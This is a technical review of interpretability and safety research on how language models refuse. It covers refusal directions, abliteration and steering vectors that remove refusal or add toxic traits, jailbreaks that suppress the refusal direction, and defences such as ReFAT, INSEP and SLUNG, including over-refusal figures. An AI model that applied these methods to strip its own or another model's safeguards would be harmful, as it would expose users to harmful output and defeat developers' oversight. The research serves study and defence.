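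Let g be the share of harmful requests that a model does not refuse, and h the share of its answers to those requests that are harmful. The rate of harmful output is then g × h. If refusal training has brought g down to 0.02 while h is 0.9, the rate is 1.8%, which looks safe. A vector that raises g to 0.95 would raise the rate to 85.5%. In a model whose h is only 0.05, the same vector would raise the rate to just under 5%. (This assumes that h is the same for requests the model would normally refuse, which is a simplification.) A low g is enough to meet the output condition, because that condition concerns only the product, but if a vector removes refusal, the rate of harmful output will be close to h.

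### Removing a gate and adding a trait

A vector can also make output harmful by adding a trait, such as contempt or cruelty, to whatever the model writes. The toxic vectors in GPT-2 are of this kind, because the model had no refusals to remove. Lee and colleagues only subtracted their vectors, but to create training data they used PPLM to steer GPT-2 towards toxicity with the probe. GPT-2 then wrote toxic continuations of Wikipedia sentences, which would rarely prompt such text otherwise. PPLM does not use one fixed vector, so the comparison is only approximate. The "evil" vector that researchers gave a model during training in August 2025 also adds a trait.

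Harmless requests best distinguish a vector that removes a gate from one that adds a trait. Someone who asks for a cake recipe should get about the same recipe with or without the gate, but adding a vector for contempt may produce a recipe with insults. Removing a gate is therefore dangerous mainly when someone asks for harmful answers, while adding a trait can also harm people who make harmless requests, and it can happen by accident in training.

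A vector's name doesn't show whether it changes a trait, suppresses refusal, or does both. "Self-awareness" sounds like a trait, but the vector of that name had a weaker effect on compliance without its overlap with the refusal direction, so at least part of its effect came from suppressing refusal. Subtracting the overlap in this way gives a rough idea of how much of a vector's effect comes from each.

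A developer trying to meet the vector condition needs different defenses against these two kinds of vector. The developer can counter vectors that remove a gate by making the gate harder to remove, or by lowering h so that there is little behind it. Circuit breakers and pruning, methods from 2024 to 2026 that disable harmful generation while keeping recognition, are meant to lower h. Strengthening refusal doesn't help against a vector for contempt, because the vector can act on a harmless request, such as one for a recipe, that the model has no reason to refuse. The developer would have to make contemptuous writing hard to produce. That puts understanding at greater risk, since the direction that detected toxic comments in GPT-2 also controlled toxic writing. GPT-2 is a small model from 2019, and whether detection and production overlap as closely in larger models is an open question.

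The refusal direction may reflect the content of requests as well as the model's refusal, because the harmful and harmless instructions whose averages it compares differ in both. A model that no longer refuses could have stopped recognising that a request is harmful, or it could still recognise the harm and answer anyway. Experiments from July 2025 indicate that models represent harmfulness separately from refusal.

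### How many refusal directions there are

Arditi and colleagues refer to a "single" direction in their paper's title. Later researchers agree that one direction is enough to control refusal, but not that there is only one.

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for refusal directions by their effects instead of averaging activations. A direction counted if adding it made refusals more likely and removing it affected the answers to harmful requests but not to harmless ones. In Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models, they found *cones* of such directions. A two-dimensional cone is like the range of compass bearings from north to east, where every bearing in the range controls refusal if north and east both do. They found cones with up to five dimensions in all the models they tested, although the weakest directions in a cone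 became less effective as they added dimensions. Larger models seemed to support more dimensions. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5, whose activations hold 5,120 numbers, supported higher-dimensional cones than the 1.5-billion-parameter version, whose activations hold 1,536.

A cone alone doesn't prove that a model has several mechanisms for refusing, since directions within it can overlap, as north and north-east do. Even two directions at right angles may not be independent. When Wollschläger and colleagues removed one of a perpendicular pair, the other became weaker in later layers, because those layers mix the model's activations in complicated ways. They therefore used a stricter test, that removing one direction must leave the strength of the other unchanged at every layer. Several directions passed. In Gemma 2 2B, removing more of these independent directions together had a greater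 effect on refusal, which suggests that they belong to different mechanisms. However, the search optimised all the directions toward the same target answers and may have missed others.

The study also shows that the original difference-in-means method picks up more than refusal. Removing the direction it finds lowered Qwen 2.5 14B's score on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions, from 70.8 to 63.3. Removing the direction found by the new search lowered it only to 67.9. Some of the larger drop therefore came from the averages mixing refusal with truthfulness, not from the loss of refusal itself.

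Models also refuse for reasons other than safety. They may decline because a question is incomplete, asks for something they cannot do, or treats them as a person. In February 2026, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues computed a separate direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal in three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters (*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*). The directions were clearly different, with cosine similarities mostly between 0.4 and 0.6 and a few pairs nearly at right angles.

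Yet the 11 directions had almost the same effect when the researchers added them. The researchers tested this on 200 prompts, half of which deserved a refusal, chosen so that each unsteered model refused half of those and half of the harmless ones. In Gemma 2 9B, strong steering along any of the directions raised correct refusals to between 92% and 100%, and wrongful refusals to between 93% and 100%. Overall accuracy stayed at about 50%, the same as chance, because steering made the model refuse more often without making it more selective. The other two models behaved similarly, although the direction for incomplete questions worked less well in them.

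The directions differed mainly in how they made the model refuse. One made it say it was not human, another made it say briefly that it did not understand, and others produced moral objections or professional disclaimers. Joad and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to break down the activations and found a small core of features shared by all kinds of refusal, plus a long tail of features specific to one or a few kinds. Any of the 11 directions contains enough of the core to trigger a refusal. Removing a direction had a more selective effect. Without the direction for safety refusals, the models still refused roughly 30% to 50% of the requests in the categories unrelated to safety.

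A model fails the vector condition if even one vector is effective, so these chat models fail it whether or not others exist. The existence of others makes a developer's task harder, because a defence against one refusal direction may leave several more that work.

### Training a model to refuse while its activations are disturbed

Several groups have tried to make refusal harder to remove by training models to refuse even when the refusal direction is missing. Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024) introduced one such method, ReFAT, in *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training*. They first studied ordinary jailbreak prompts, which work through text alone. Four quite different types of prompt all shifted a model's activations roughly opposite to the refusal direction, and the prompts stopped working when the researchers restored the normal value along that direction.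 So at least some jailbreaks disable refusal in the same way a vector does, and training that strengthens refusal should help against both.

ReFAT fine-tunes a chat model on 5,000 harmful requests paired with refusals, 5,000 harmless requests paired with helpful answers, and 150 harmless requests that sound risky. For some of the harmful requests, ReFAT suppresses the refusal direction during training, so the model has to learn to refuse without it. ReFAT recalculates the direction every four steps because training keeps changing it.

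When the researchers disturbed the finished models in the same way, Llama-3-8B gave harmful answers to 10% of harmful requests, compared with 53% before the training. The rate fell from 86% to 21% for Mistral-7B and from 93% to 19% for Gemma-7B. The researchers measured over-refusal with 100 harmless requests that sound risky. Llama and Gemma answered about as many of these after the training as before (97.6% and 97.2% for Llama, 88.7% and 89.2% for Gemma), but Mistral went from answering 92.4% to 88.4%. Ordinary refusal training on the same examples also left Mistral at 88.4%, so the disturbance during training does not seem to have caused the drop. The defence was weaker when a jailbreak drew the model into another language or a colloquial variety of English, probably because the direction came from standard English instructions.

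In *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks*, Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025) tried to make refusal harder to delete by changing how models refuse. ("Abliteration" is an informal name for deleting refusal from a model.) They suspected that refusal is easy to isolate because most refusals are short and begin the same way, so they trained three small models to give a neutral overview of the topic, then refuse, then explain why. After an attempt to delete refusal from both, these models still refused 91% to 97% of harmful requests, while the ordinary versions refused 14% to 21%. The training lowered their scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, by 0.6 to 1.3 points.

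The attempted deletion also damaged these models more than ordinary ones. Llama-2-7B with extended refusals lost a further 4.6 points on MMLU and produced coherent text only 89% of the time. Refusal had become entangled with the model's general abilities, which helps the defender because removing the refusals also makes the model worse. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (Labunets, 2026) found evidence for the same explanation in a one-billion-parameter model. Refusals with repetitive openings were easy to remove, and varying the openings made removal harder.

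Other defences have done less well in their own developers' tests. *Abliteration Mitigation via Refusal Aliases* (Truong, 2026) describes AMRA, a method that edits a model's parameters to hide the refusal signal. After an attack, Llama-3-8B's refusal score was only 2.16 points higher with AMRA than without it. Gemma-2-9B's score was 14.70 points higher, but the model produced harmful output at about the same rate as without the defence.

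### What happened when others tested the defences

The most extensive comparison so far comes from researchers at JPMorgan, Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *INSEP*. They retrained six earlier defences on eight models with 1 to 14 billion parameters and exposed each to five attacks. A low rate of harmful answers was not enough for a good score, since a model that produces gibberish or refuses everything also gives few harmful answers. Their overall score multiplies three numbers:

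(1 − harm) × the lowest of (coherence, directness, 1 − over-refusal) × share of MMLU accuracy retained

Directness is the share of responses that answer the question. The formula takes the lowest of the three measures of behaviour, so fluent prose cannot raise the score of a defence that constantly over-refuses.

The table gives some of their results. The first three columns of figures are for Qwen2.5-7B, with harm measured after the refusal direction is removed, and the last is the average overall score across the models. LAT (latent adversarial training) resembles ReFAT but changes the activations in whatever way most encourages harmful answers, instead of suppressing one known direction.

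| Defence | Harm (0 to 1) | Harmless requests refused | Coherent responses | Average overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 5% | 99% | 0.47 |
| ReFAT | 0.73 | 4% | 99% | 0.39 |
| LAT | 0.61 | 8% | 87% | 0.52 |
| AMRA | 0.04 | 33% | 54% | 0.38 |
| INSEP | 0.05 | 6% | 100% | 0.80 |

ReFAT did not match its original results. It caused no extra over-refusal on Qwen, but it also gave little protection, and on five of the eight models it scored below the undefended model. It helped on a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters, one of the types on which Yu and colleagues had reported success, so the method may not transfer well to other models. AMRA achieved low harm largely by breaking the model. LAT did the same on one small Llama model, where harm was close to zero because the model refused 86% of harmless requests. Each of the six earlier defences, which do not include extended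 refusals, scored below the undefended model at least once.

INSEP, the method that came first, is Brugere and colleagues' own. It tries to make the refusal direction useless as a clue. If harmful requests have an average position m₁ along the direction and harmless ones m₂, with variances s₁² and s₂², their separability is

d = (m₁ − m₂)² / (s₁² + s₂²)

With averages of 6 and 0 and variances of 2, d is 9, and the two groups hardly overlap. If training narrows the gap between the averages to 1 without changing the variances, d falls to 0.25, and the remaining difference has little to do with harm. INSEP lowers d while other parts of its loss reward the model for refusing and answering as before. The model must then base its refusals on something other than position along this line.

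The ranking needs some caution because Brugere and colleagues designed both the comparison and INSEP, the method that ranked first. They ran the other defences with their published default settings, and searching for better settings improved most of the methods they tried it on, by up to 0.32 points. INSEP is also the only defence that trains specifically against one of the five attacks. Brugere and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test an attacker who searches for a new direction in the defended model, as Wollschläger and colleagues did in undefended models. They also did not test harmful fine-tuning. They describe INSEP as making attacks harder but not impossible.

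We should expect such limits because a model that refuses harmful requests and answers harmless ones has to distinguish them somewhere in its activations, and the next attack could target whatever it uses to do so. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) gives an example. Activation consistency training taught models to resist jailbreaks, but largely by adding one more linear refusal direction. Adding this direction to an undefended model made it refuse nearly all the jailbreaks, along with about 21% of harmless prompts at the strongest setting. Subtracting it from the defended model undid most of the protection, because the model had kept its ability to write harmful answers.

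## 2025: training on harmful text without training the model to write it

Refusal training starts from a model that can already write harmful text. Filtering that text out of the training data makes the model worse at recognising it, and labelling it makes harmful continuations easier to elicit. *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data* (Wang, Finlayson and colleagues, 2025) introduced SLUNG (selective loss to understand but not generate), which keeps harmful text in the training data but stops rewarding the model for predicting the harmful words. It is the most direct attempt so far to build a model that can understand harmful text without being able to produce it.

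### A separate loss for risky words

SLUNG uses a classifier to label every token in the training text as high-risk or low-risk. Let p be the probability the model assigns to the actual next token. On low-risk tokens, the model trains with the ordinary next-token loss, −log p. On high-risk tokens, *masked* SLUNG sets the loss to zero, and *unlikelihood* SLUNG uses −log(1 − p), which increases with p. The total loss is the sum over all tokens.

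The table shows what happens to a token with a probability of 0.2. The last column gives the push on the token's raw score, the number the model computes for each token before converting the scores into probabilities.

| Loss on the token | Formula | Value at p = 0.2 | Push on the raw score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | −log p | 1.61 | +0.8 (probability rises) |
| Masked | 0 | 0 | 0 (no direct effect) |
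| Unlikelihood | −log(1 − p) | 0.22 | −0.2 (probability falls) |

If the model gives a token probability p, the normal push is 1 − p and the unlikelihood push is −p. The penalty therefore weakens as the token becomes less likely. At a probability of 0.01, the unlikelihood push is only −0.01.

Masking indirectly lowers the probability of harmful words. In the earlier example, an opening phrase leads to an insult in 2 of every 100 documents. With masking, the model learns only from the 98 harmless continuations, and because the probabilities have to add up to 1, the insult's probability shrinks towards zero. Unlike a model trained with labels, this one has no "toxic" label that would raise that probability again.

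This works only where harmless words sometimes follow the same kind of text. In the middle of a long tirade, nearly every next word is high-risk, so masking removes nearly all the training there. The model's continuation then depends on what it has learned elsewhere. A user can easily create this situation by giving the model the first half of a tirade.

### Learning from words the model never has to predict

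The model still reads the high-risk tokens. Suppose a forum comment contains an insult, and the next user replies, "Reported. Please ban this account." The reply is low-risk, so the model trains on it normally, and it can predict "Reported" much better if its activations at the insult represent the comment as abusive. Training therefore changes how the model processes the insult, but only in ways that help it predict the low-risk words that follow.

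In *Decoupling Token Roles in Autoregressive Pretraining*, Yuan, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested this division more generally. They distinguish a token's role as a target the model learns to predict from its role as context for predicting later tokens. In some training texts, they replaced about 10% of the tokens with wrong ones that a small language model had chosen to fit the preceding words. Masking the loss on exactly these tokens repaired none of the damage to the finished models. Marking the same tokens as unreliable in the input, which affects how the model uses them as context, repaired about 40% of it.

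The result supports the idea behind SLUNG, even though the wrong tokens were not harmful text, because a model still learns from tokens when a developer masks their loss. This also means masking can't prevent the model from learning what it picks up by reading. Yuan and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Kosireddy and Lucas reporting that a model's activations still encode which tokens were at the masked positions.

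### Toxic comments

Wang and colleagues tested SLUNG on OLMo 1B, an open model with about a billion parameters whose developers had filtered its training data for toxicity. They took a copy of the model saved late in pretraining and repeated the last stretch, about 4 billion tokens, replacing some of the documents with toxic ones from Reddit. The toxic documents made up 212 million tokens, or roughly 5%.

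A classifier scored each Reddit sentence from 0 (not toxic) to 1 (toxic). Even in these documents, sentences scoring below 0.0001, which counted as harmless, contained 97 million tokens. Sentences scoring above 0.99 counted as definitely toxic and contained 34 million tokens. The remaining 81 million tokens were in sentences that counted as "possibly toxic". Masked SLUNG ignored the loss on both toxic groups. Unlikelihood SLUNG penalised only the definitely toxic sentences and trained normally on the possibly toxic ones, because penalising both groups had made the model slightly worse.

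To measure generation, the researchers gave each model 2,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts and scored the continuations with Perspective. To measure understanding, they trained linear probes on each model's last-layer activations to separate toxic from non-toxic comments, using 8,000 examples from CivilComments. They then used 2,000 other examples to measure how often the probes scored a toxic comment higher than a non-toxic one.

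The original OLMo, which had seen none of the Reddit text, wrote the least toxic continuations but had the worst probe results. Training on only the harmless Reddit sentences did not improve recognition, so a model seems to need to train on toxic text to get better at recognising it. Normal training on all the Reddit text did improve recognition but produced clearly the most toxic model. Models trained with either version of SLUNG recognised toxic text better than the normally trained model and wrote less toxic text. They still had the best combinations of recognition and low toxicity after the researchers trained all the models to follow instructions.

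In shorter runs with 20 to 320 million toxic tokens, however, adding more toxic text improved recognition in the masked models but also made their output more toxic, though much less so than with normal training. So the models learned something about writing toxic text from sentences they never had to predict, or perhaps from toxic sentences the classifier had missed.

The unlikelihood version was worse than the masking version at predicting harmless Reddit text. On unseen, non-toxic Reddit documents, perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts a text, was 17.91 with the penalty and 17.14 with masking. On general text the two were practically equal. Penalising toxic Reddit comments apparently made the model worse at writing like a Reddit user in general.

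### Invented authors

In the other experiment, the model had to learn facts about people without writing their names. Wang and colleagues used TOFU, a set of questions and answers about fictional authors, so that OLMo could not already know anything about them. They fine-tuned OLMo on the answers alone, with the authors' names as the high-risk tokens, and then asked it the questions. OpenAI's GPT-4o graded the responses.

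| Model | Responses containing a name | Fully correct | Partly correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo without fine-tuning | 57.5% | 3.5% | 15.5% |
| Direct training | 34.3% | 28.2% | 51.4% |
| Masked SLUNG | 4.1% | 20.8% | 44.0% |
| Unlikelihood SLUNG | 1.5% | 22.3% | 43.6% |

Even the directly trained model answered little more than a quarter of the questions fully correctly. The models trained with SLUNG kept most of its gain over the original OLMo, giving about a fifth to a quarter fewer fully correct answers than the directly trained model. The difference in correct answers between the two SLUNG versions is within the variation between repeated runs. When asked what the invented novelist Roshni Rahman is best known for, the masked model began its answer with "She" and correctly named the genre.

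Masking probably suppressed the names so well without any penalty for the same reason as with the insult. When some training answers begin with a name and others with a pronoun, masking the names leaves the model only the pronouns to learn from. Wang and colleagues conclude that removing the incentive to generate certain tokens is enough to discourage a model from writing them.

### Untrained and unable

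These experiments show that the training discourages a model from writing certain text, but they don't show that it removes the ability. The original OLMo often included names because it copied them from the questions. The questions put to the masked model contained the names too, so when it wrote "she" instead, it could most likely still copy the name and had only learned not to. The finished models in the toxicity experiment may also have kept the ability to write toxic text, since they had read millions of toxic tokens and used the same parameters to read and to write.

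The test of toxic output was also easier to pass than the one Gehman and colleagues designed, because the model always wrote its most probable token. If a slur had a probability of 0.40 and a harmless word 0.45, the slur would never appear. The original test drew 25 samples per prompt and would reveal such a slur quickly. The result is therefore some evidence that the output condition holds on ordinary prompts, but Wang and colleagues left jailbreaks to future work.

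They did not test the vector condition either, although the direction of their own toxicity probe was an obvious candidate, given the effect of such a direction in GPT-2. An important missing experiment is to add the probe's direction to a SLUNG model and measure how toxic its writing becomes. If the writing stays non-toxic, SLUNG has separated reading from writing more than refusal training did. If it becomes toxic, SLUNG has mainly produced a better-behaved model, and the model's improved recognition of toxicity may even have given an attacker a cleaner direction to use.

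The measure of understanding is also limited, since a successful probe doesn't show that the model can explain a veiled threat or advise the person who received it. The experiment with invented authors did require the model to use what it had learned, but the text was harmless biography.

SLUNG also depends on its labels. When the classifier misses a toxic sentence, the model learns to write it like any other text. When the classifier flags a harmless sentence, the model loses useful training or, in the unlikelihood version, learns to avoid harmless language. The 81 million "possibly toxic" tokens show how much text is neither clearly toxic nor clearly harmless. *IF-GUIDE* (2025) instead estimates how much each training token contributes to a model's toxicity, then penalises the most influential tokens and the words around them. This could catch text that makes a model toxic without looking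 toxic to a classifier.

Finally, OLMo 1B is a small model, and SLUNG affected only the end of its pretraining. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) gives one indication that masking matters in a much larger model. It describes models with 120 billion parameters that trained on text containing an invented marker word throughout part of their training. After fine-tuning on risky advice, a model that had never been trained to predict the marker was markedly safer than an otherwise identical one that had. But only the marker was masked, the model trained on the surrounding text as usual, and the paper calls the mechanism poorly understood.

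### Masking compared with removal

The closest thing to an independent test of masked SLUNG is in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026), which had a different aim. Rathi and Radford tried to keep models ignorant of medicine, a stand-in for dangerous knowledge, while preserving their knowledge of the neighbouring subject of biology. Unlike Wang and colleagues, they trained their models from scratch, at sizes from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters.

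The researchers filtered individual tokens in two ways. Loss masking works as in SLUNG, so the model reads the medical words but isn't trained to predict them. Removal also masks the loss, but replaces each medical word with a placeholder so the model can't read it. Comparing the two shows how reading the words affects the model when it isn't trained to predict them.

Reading about medicine left a model considerably closer to writing about it, even though the model was never trained to write the words. Rathi and Radford fine-tuned their largest models on medical text until they predicted it as well as an unfiltered model did. They did the same with a model treated with RMU, a method that scrambles a finished model's internal representations of a subject. The masked model, which had read medical text without being trained to produce it, needed about 3 times as much text as the RMU model. The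 removal model, which was trained with the medical text taken out, needed about 13 times as much as the RMU model.

This is the best evidence so far against the idea that masking cleanly separates understanding harmful content from producing it. It concerns fine-tuning, which neither of the two conditions covers, and medical prose may differ from threats or insults. Still, masking did better than filtering out whole documents, which required only about 1.5 times as much text as RMU.

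Filtering tokens also did less damage to neighbouring subjects than filtering documents. A long article on farming may contain two sentences about an infection, and a document filter has to keep or discard the whole article. When Rathi and Radford compared filters that made models equally bad at predicting medical text, the models trained on token-filtered data were better at biology.

The advantage grew with model size. An unfiltered model could match the medical predictions of the 1.8-billion-parameter removal model with about one seven-thousandth of the computing power, compared with about one thirtieth for document filtering. These ratios measure how well the models predict text, not what they can do, but the larger models also failed practical tests. They scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions. When they answered health questions in their own words, token filtering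 made correct answers at least ten times rarer, and one model wrote that "bone cysts are a type of bacteria".

This result differs from that of the experiment with invented authors, in which masking made the model lose only about a quarter of its fully correct answers. In that experiment, the researchers masked only the names, and the model still learned to write the ordinary words that expressed the facts (a genre, a prize, a parent's profession). In the medical experiment, the masked words expressed the knowledge itself. Masking therefore seems to preserve understanding only where the model can express it in words that the developer doesn't mask.

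Harmful language might be a favourable case by this standard, because a model can use harmless words to explain that a note is a threat or why a remark is insulting. The prospects are worse for technical knowledge, because explaining why a laboratory procedure is dangerous takes much the same words as describing the procedure.

### Teaching a filtered model to respond

A model with no knowledge of a subject still has to respond when a user asks about it. Rathi and Radford trained their 1.8-billion-parameter chat models to refuse health questions and answer other questions normally, then tested them on new questions of both kinds.

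The model trained with removal refused health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, but did not refuse noticeably more ordinary questions. The model trained with masking refused slightly fewer health questions than the unfiltered one. The model trained with document filtering did worst, refusing ordinary questions almost as often as health questions. Token filtering therefore did not prevent the models from learning a suitable response, and removal helped them learn it.

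Rathi and Radford's explanation makes this less encouraging for receive-side understanding. A filtered model can learn to refuse by distinguishing words it has learned to use from words it hasn't. Probes on the filtered models' activations separated medical from non-medical words almost as well as probes on an unfiltered model, and the gap narrowed as the models grew. But probes on the filtered models did worse at distinguishing neurology from infectious disease. The filtered models could detect that a question was medical but didn't represent very well what kind of medicine it was about.

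That is enough for a blanket refusal, but it would not help the shopkeeper who receives a veiled threat. It also wouldn't work as well for toxicity, because toxic remarks are mostly made up of words that also appear in the model's harmless training text. This may be why toxicity filtering weakened recognition in the earlier studies, while medical filtering left the simpler distinction almost intact.

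Label errors were a problem here too. Rathi and Radford built a good token classifier by labeling examples with the features of a sparse autoencoder, then training a smaller model on them. When they deliberately corrupted some of the classifier's labels, even a small increase in errors made filtering much less effective. A developer can compensate by filtering more aggressively, but this removes more harmless text, and a model needs to be larger to make up for the loss.

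### Confining harmful learning to removable parts

*Gradient routing* is less sensitive to missing labels. Training normally computes a gradient from each example and uses it to adjust every parameter to lower the loss. Gradient routing blocks part of the gradient, so that examples of an unwanted subject adjust only a chosen part of the network. The developer deletes that part after training.

Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, first tried this on a 28-million-parameter model trained on children's stories. They added extra units to some layers and directed learning from stories about forests and trees towards them, then deleted the extra units and briefly retrained the model on other stories. When they labelled only some of the forest stories, the method removed more of the subject than filtering did, but it also made the model worse at stories on other subjects.

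They call their explanation *absorption*. Once the extra units have specialised in forests, they also become active on unlabelled forest stories. Because these units already do much of the predicting, the rest of the network learns less about the subject. In a larger, 700-million-parameter model, the researchers directed learning from only 20 tokens, such as "virus" and "vaccine". After deletion and some retraining, the model remained worse at text about virology, even when they left those 20 tokens out of the measurement.

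Routing can make the vector condition harder to meet, though, until the developer deletes the chosen part. Cloud and colleagues directed everything a model learned from predicting the word "California" into a single number in its activations. That number also came to represent related words such as "Oregon" and "Sacramento", and raising it made the model write about California. A developer who did the same with harmful text would have built a very simple steering vector for it. To make the method safe, the developer has to delete the chosen part before anyone else gets the model.

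Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, improved the method by directly blocking the adjustments to parameters. They also switched off the removable part when the model read text that was certainly harmless, so that the rest of the network learned to work without it. They trained one model, with 64 million parameters, on English and Spanish stories, aiming to make its Spanish removable, and left 144 million Spanish tokens unlabeled. After they deleted the removable part, the model was about as good at Spanish as an ordinary model that had seen fewer than one million Spanish tokens. Less Spanish leaked into the rest of the network in larger models, at least up to this size.

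On Wikipedia articles, with biology as the unwanted subject, a 254-million-parameter model needed 350 steps of fine-tuning to relearn what had been in the deleted part. This was the same number as with strict document filtering, while the RMU model needed only 50. The method took about 5% to 6% more computing power to reach the same general performance.

In the newest version, described in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) gave a model with 800 million parameters separate modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a programming language. A company could then run one network with different modules for different customers, or delete the dangerous modules before publishing the model's parameters. When half of the training data had no labels, deletion left the model about as good at the unwanted subjects as an ordinary model after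 60% of its training, compared with 85% for filtering. The 60% figure is high partly because much of what helps a model predict a virology paper is general knowledge of language. In tests with complete labels and models of up to 5 billion parameters, removal was more effective in larger models.

These methods come closer than SLUNG to making a model unable to write about a subject, but they mostly remove its understanding of that subject too. A model without its virology module, for example, has lost what it used both to read and to write virology papers. All three studies judge removal mainly by how badly the model predicts text on the unwanted subject, which doesn't test whether it can still recognise a dangerous question.

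A developer could try to combine the two approaches. The loss on harmful words would adjust only a removable part of the network, as in gradient routing, and the loss on the harmless words after them would adjust the rest, as in SLUNG. Deleting the removable part might then take away much of the model's ability to write harmful text while leaving its ability to understand it. Absorption could also catch some harmful sentences that the classifier missed. The medical results suggest that the remaining network would still be a good starting point for retraining the ability to write such text. It is also uncertain whether the division would survive the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Roland and colleagues write that post-training could either reinforce or erode the separation between their modules.

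## 2025: whether harmful text belongs in the training data

SLUNG and gradient routing both need a special training procedure. A developer using ordinary training has a simpler choice between keeping harmful text in the data and removing it. Studies published in 2025 reached opposite answers. One found that toxicity was easier to suppress in a model trained on a good deal of abusive text. Another found that a model trained on almost no text about dangerous biology still lacked that knowledge even after later attempts to train it on the subject. The conflict between these results is limited, because writing abuse and knowing dangerous facts are different problems.

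### Why more toxic text might help

In 2024, Lee and colleagues found that post-training bypasses a model's toxic components and leaves them in place. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) drew from this the unusual conclusion that if later training can't remove what a model knows about toxicity, it may be better to strengthen that knowledge during pretraining. The model would then represent toxicity clearly enough for a developer to suppress it precisely.

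Their argument depends on how entangled a model's features are. They define the entanglement of feature *i* as

Eᵢ = the largest value of |vᵢ · vⱼ| over all other features *j*

Each v is a feature's direction, scaled to length 1, so the product is the cosine similarity of the two directions. The measure takes the absolute value because opposite directions also interfere. An entanglement of 0 means a feature overlaps with no other, and 1 means it points in the same or the opposite direction as another feature.

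An example with three features in an activation of two numbers illustrates the difficulty. If the features' lines are evenly spread, they cross at 60 degrees and each feature has an entanglement of 0.5. If two of the lines are instead 20 degrees apart and the third is 80 degrees from both, the third feature's entanglement falls to 0.17, which makes it easier to change on its own. But the entanglement of the other two rises to 0.94, which makes them harder to change on their own.

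A result called the Welch bound limits how well any arrangement can do. When a model stores N features in M dimensions, with N larger than M, the most entangled feature has an entanglement of at least

√[(N − M) / ((N − 1) × M)]

For three features in two dimensions, this gives a bound of 0.5, so the even arrangement is the best possible. Li and colleagues trained tiny transformers with four-dimensional activations on artificial sequences with 12 features. The bound in that case is √(8/44), or about 0.43.

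The 12 features came from three random processes, and the researchers made one process rarer than the others in the training data. The features from that process were the most entangled when it was rare, and their entanglement dropped sharply as its share of the data grew. The features with plenty of data had an average entanglement of about 0.8, so training did not come close to the even arrangement.

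Toxicity is rare in filtered web pages, so a model trained on them might represent it with a direction that overlaps heavily with those of common, harmless features. Subtracting that direction would then damage the model's other writing. Adding toxic text to the training data should reduce the overlap.

### Models trained partly on 4chan

Li and colleagues tested this by training OLMo 1B, the model Wang and colleagues used for SLUNG, from scratch. The training data combined C4 with posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for its abusive language. They kept the amount of clean text at about 20 billion tokens while raising the share of 4chan text from 0% to 25% in steps of five percentage points.

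The models got steadily better at identifying toxic text when prompted as the share of 4chan text in their training data grew. Their general knowledge hardly changed: accuracy on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%, went from 31.2% without 4chan text to 32.8% with 20% and back to 31.4% with 25%. The researchers also trained linear probes on the models' attention heads, the units that make up each attention step. On average, the probes were only about one percentage point more accurate in the model trained with 25% 4chan text than in the one trained without it. But the model trained with 4chan text had more heads with very accurate probes, and these heads matter most because the researchers' steering method changes only the 30 heads with the most accurate probes.

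They steered the models away from toxicity at three strengths and used Perspective to score the output's toxicity from 0 to 100. The prompts came from RealToxicityPrompts and from ToxiGen, a collection of toxic and harmless statements about demographic groups. They also measured next-token loss on ordinary web text to see how much steering worsened the models' general ability to predict text.

| Training data | Steering | Toxicity, ToxiGen | Toxicity, RealToxicityPrompts | Loss |
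|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | None | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
| Clean | Weak | 36.3 | 24.8 | 2.63 |
| Clean | Medium | 28.3 | 20.4 | 2.72 |
| Clean | Strong | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 |
| 10% toxic | None | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| 10% toxic | Weak | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| 10% toxic | Medium | 8.2 | 14.3 | 2.85 |
| 10% toxic | Strong | 2.6 | 7.1 | 3.23 |

Without steering, the model trained on 4chan data was more toxic than the clean model. With weak steering, its ToxiGen score fell to 16.3, lower than the clean model's score with strong steering. Weak steering reduced the probability it assigned to the correct next token by about 3% (as a geometric average), compared with about 24% for strong steering in the clean model. Toxicity after steering was lowest when 10% of the training data was toxic. It rose with larger shares but stayed below the clean model's.

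The advantage is smaller on RealToxicityPrompts, where medium steering of the toxic-data model and strong steering of the clean model gave similar scores (14.3 and 13.3) at a similar loss.

The table also supports the entanglement explanation less than the summary figures do. If the toxicity direction overlapped less with other features in the toxic-data model, the same steering should do less damage there. But strong steering raised the loss by 0.61 in that model and by only 0.28 in the clean one. The same setting may push harder in a model that separates toxic from harmless text more widely. Li and colleagues measured entanglement only in the tiny transformers, because nobody knows how many features a real language model stores. For OLMo, the evidence is that toxicity was easier to detect and suppress after training on toxic data, which is useful even if reduced entanglement isn't the reason.

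The toxic data also helped with DPO. After DPO, the clean model scored 29.7 on RealToxicityPrompts and the model trained with 10% toxic text scored 13.0, with almost the same loss. The toxic data helped much less with ordinary fine-tuning on good examples. In a test with automatically generated jailbreaks, both models complied with harmful requests about 80% of the time without steering. Strong steering reduced this to 46% for the clean model and 38.5% for the model trained with toxic text. The test used 200 prompts, so that difference could be due to chance.

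### A clean direction can be added as well as subtracted

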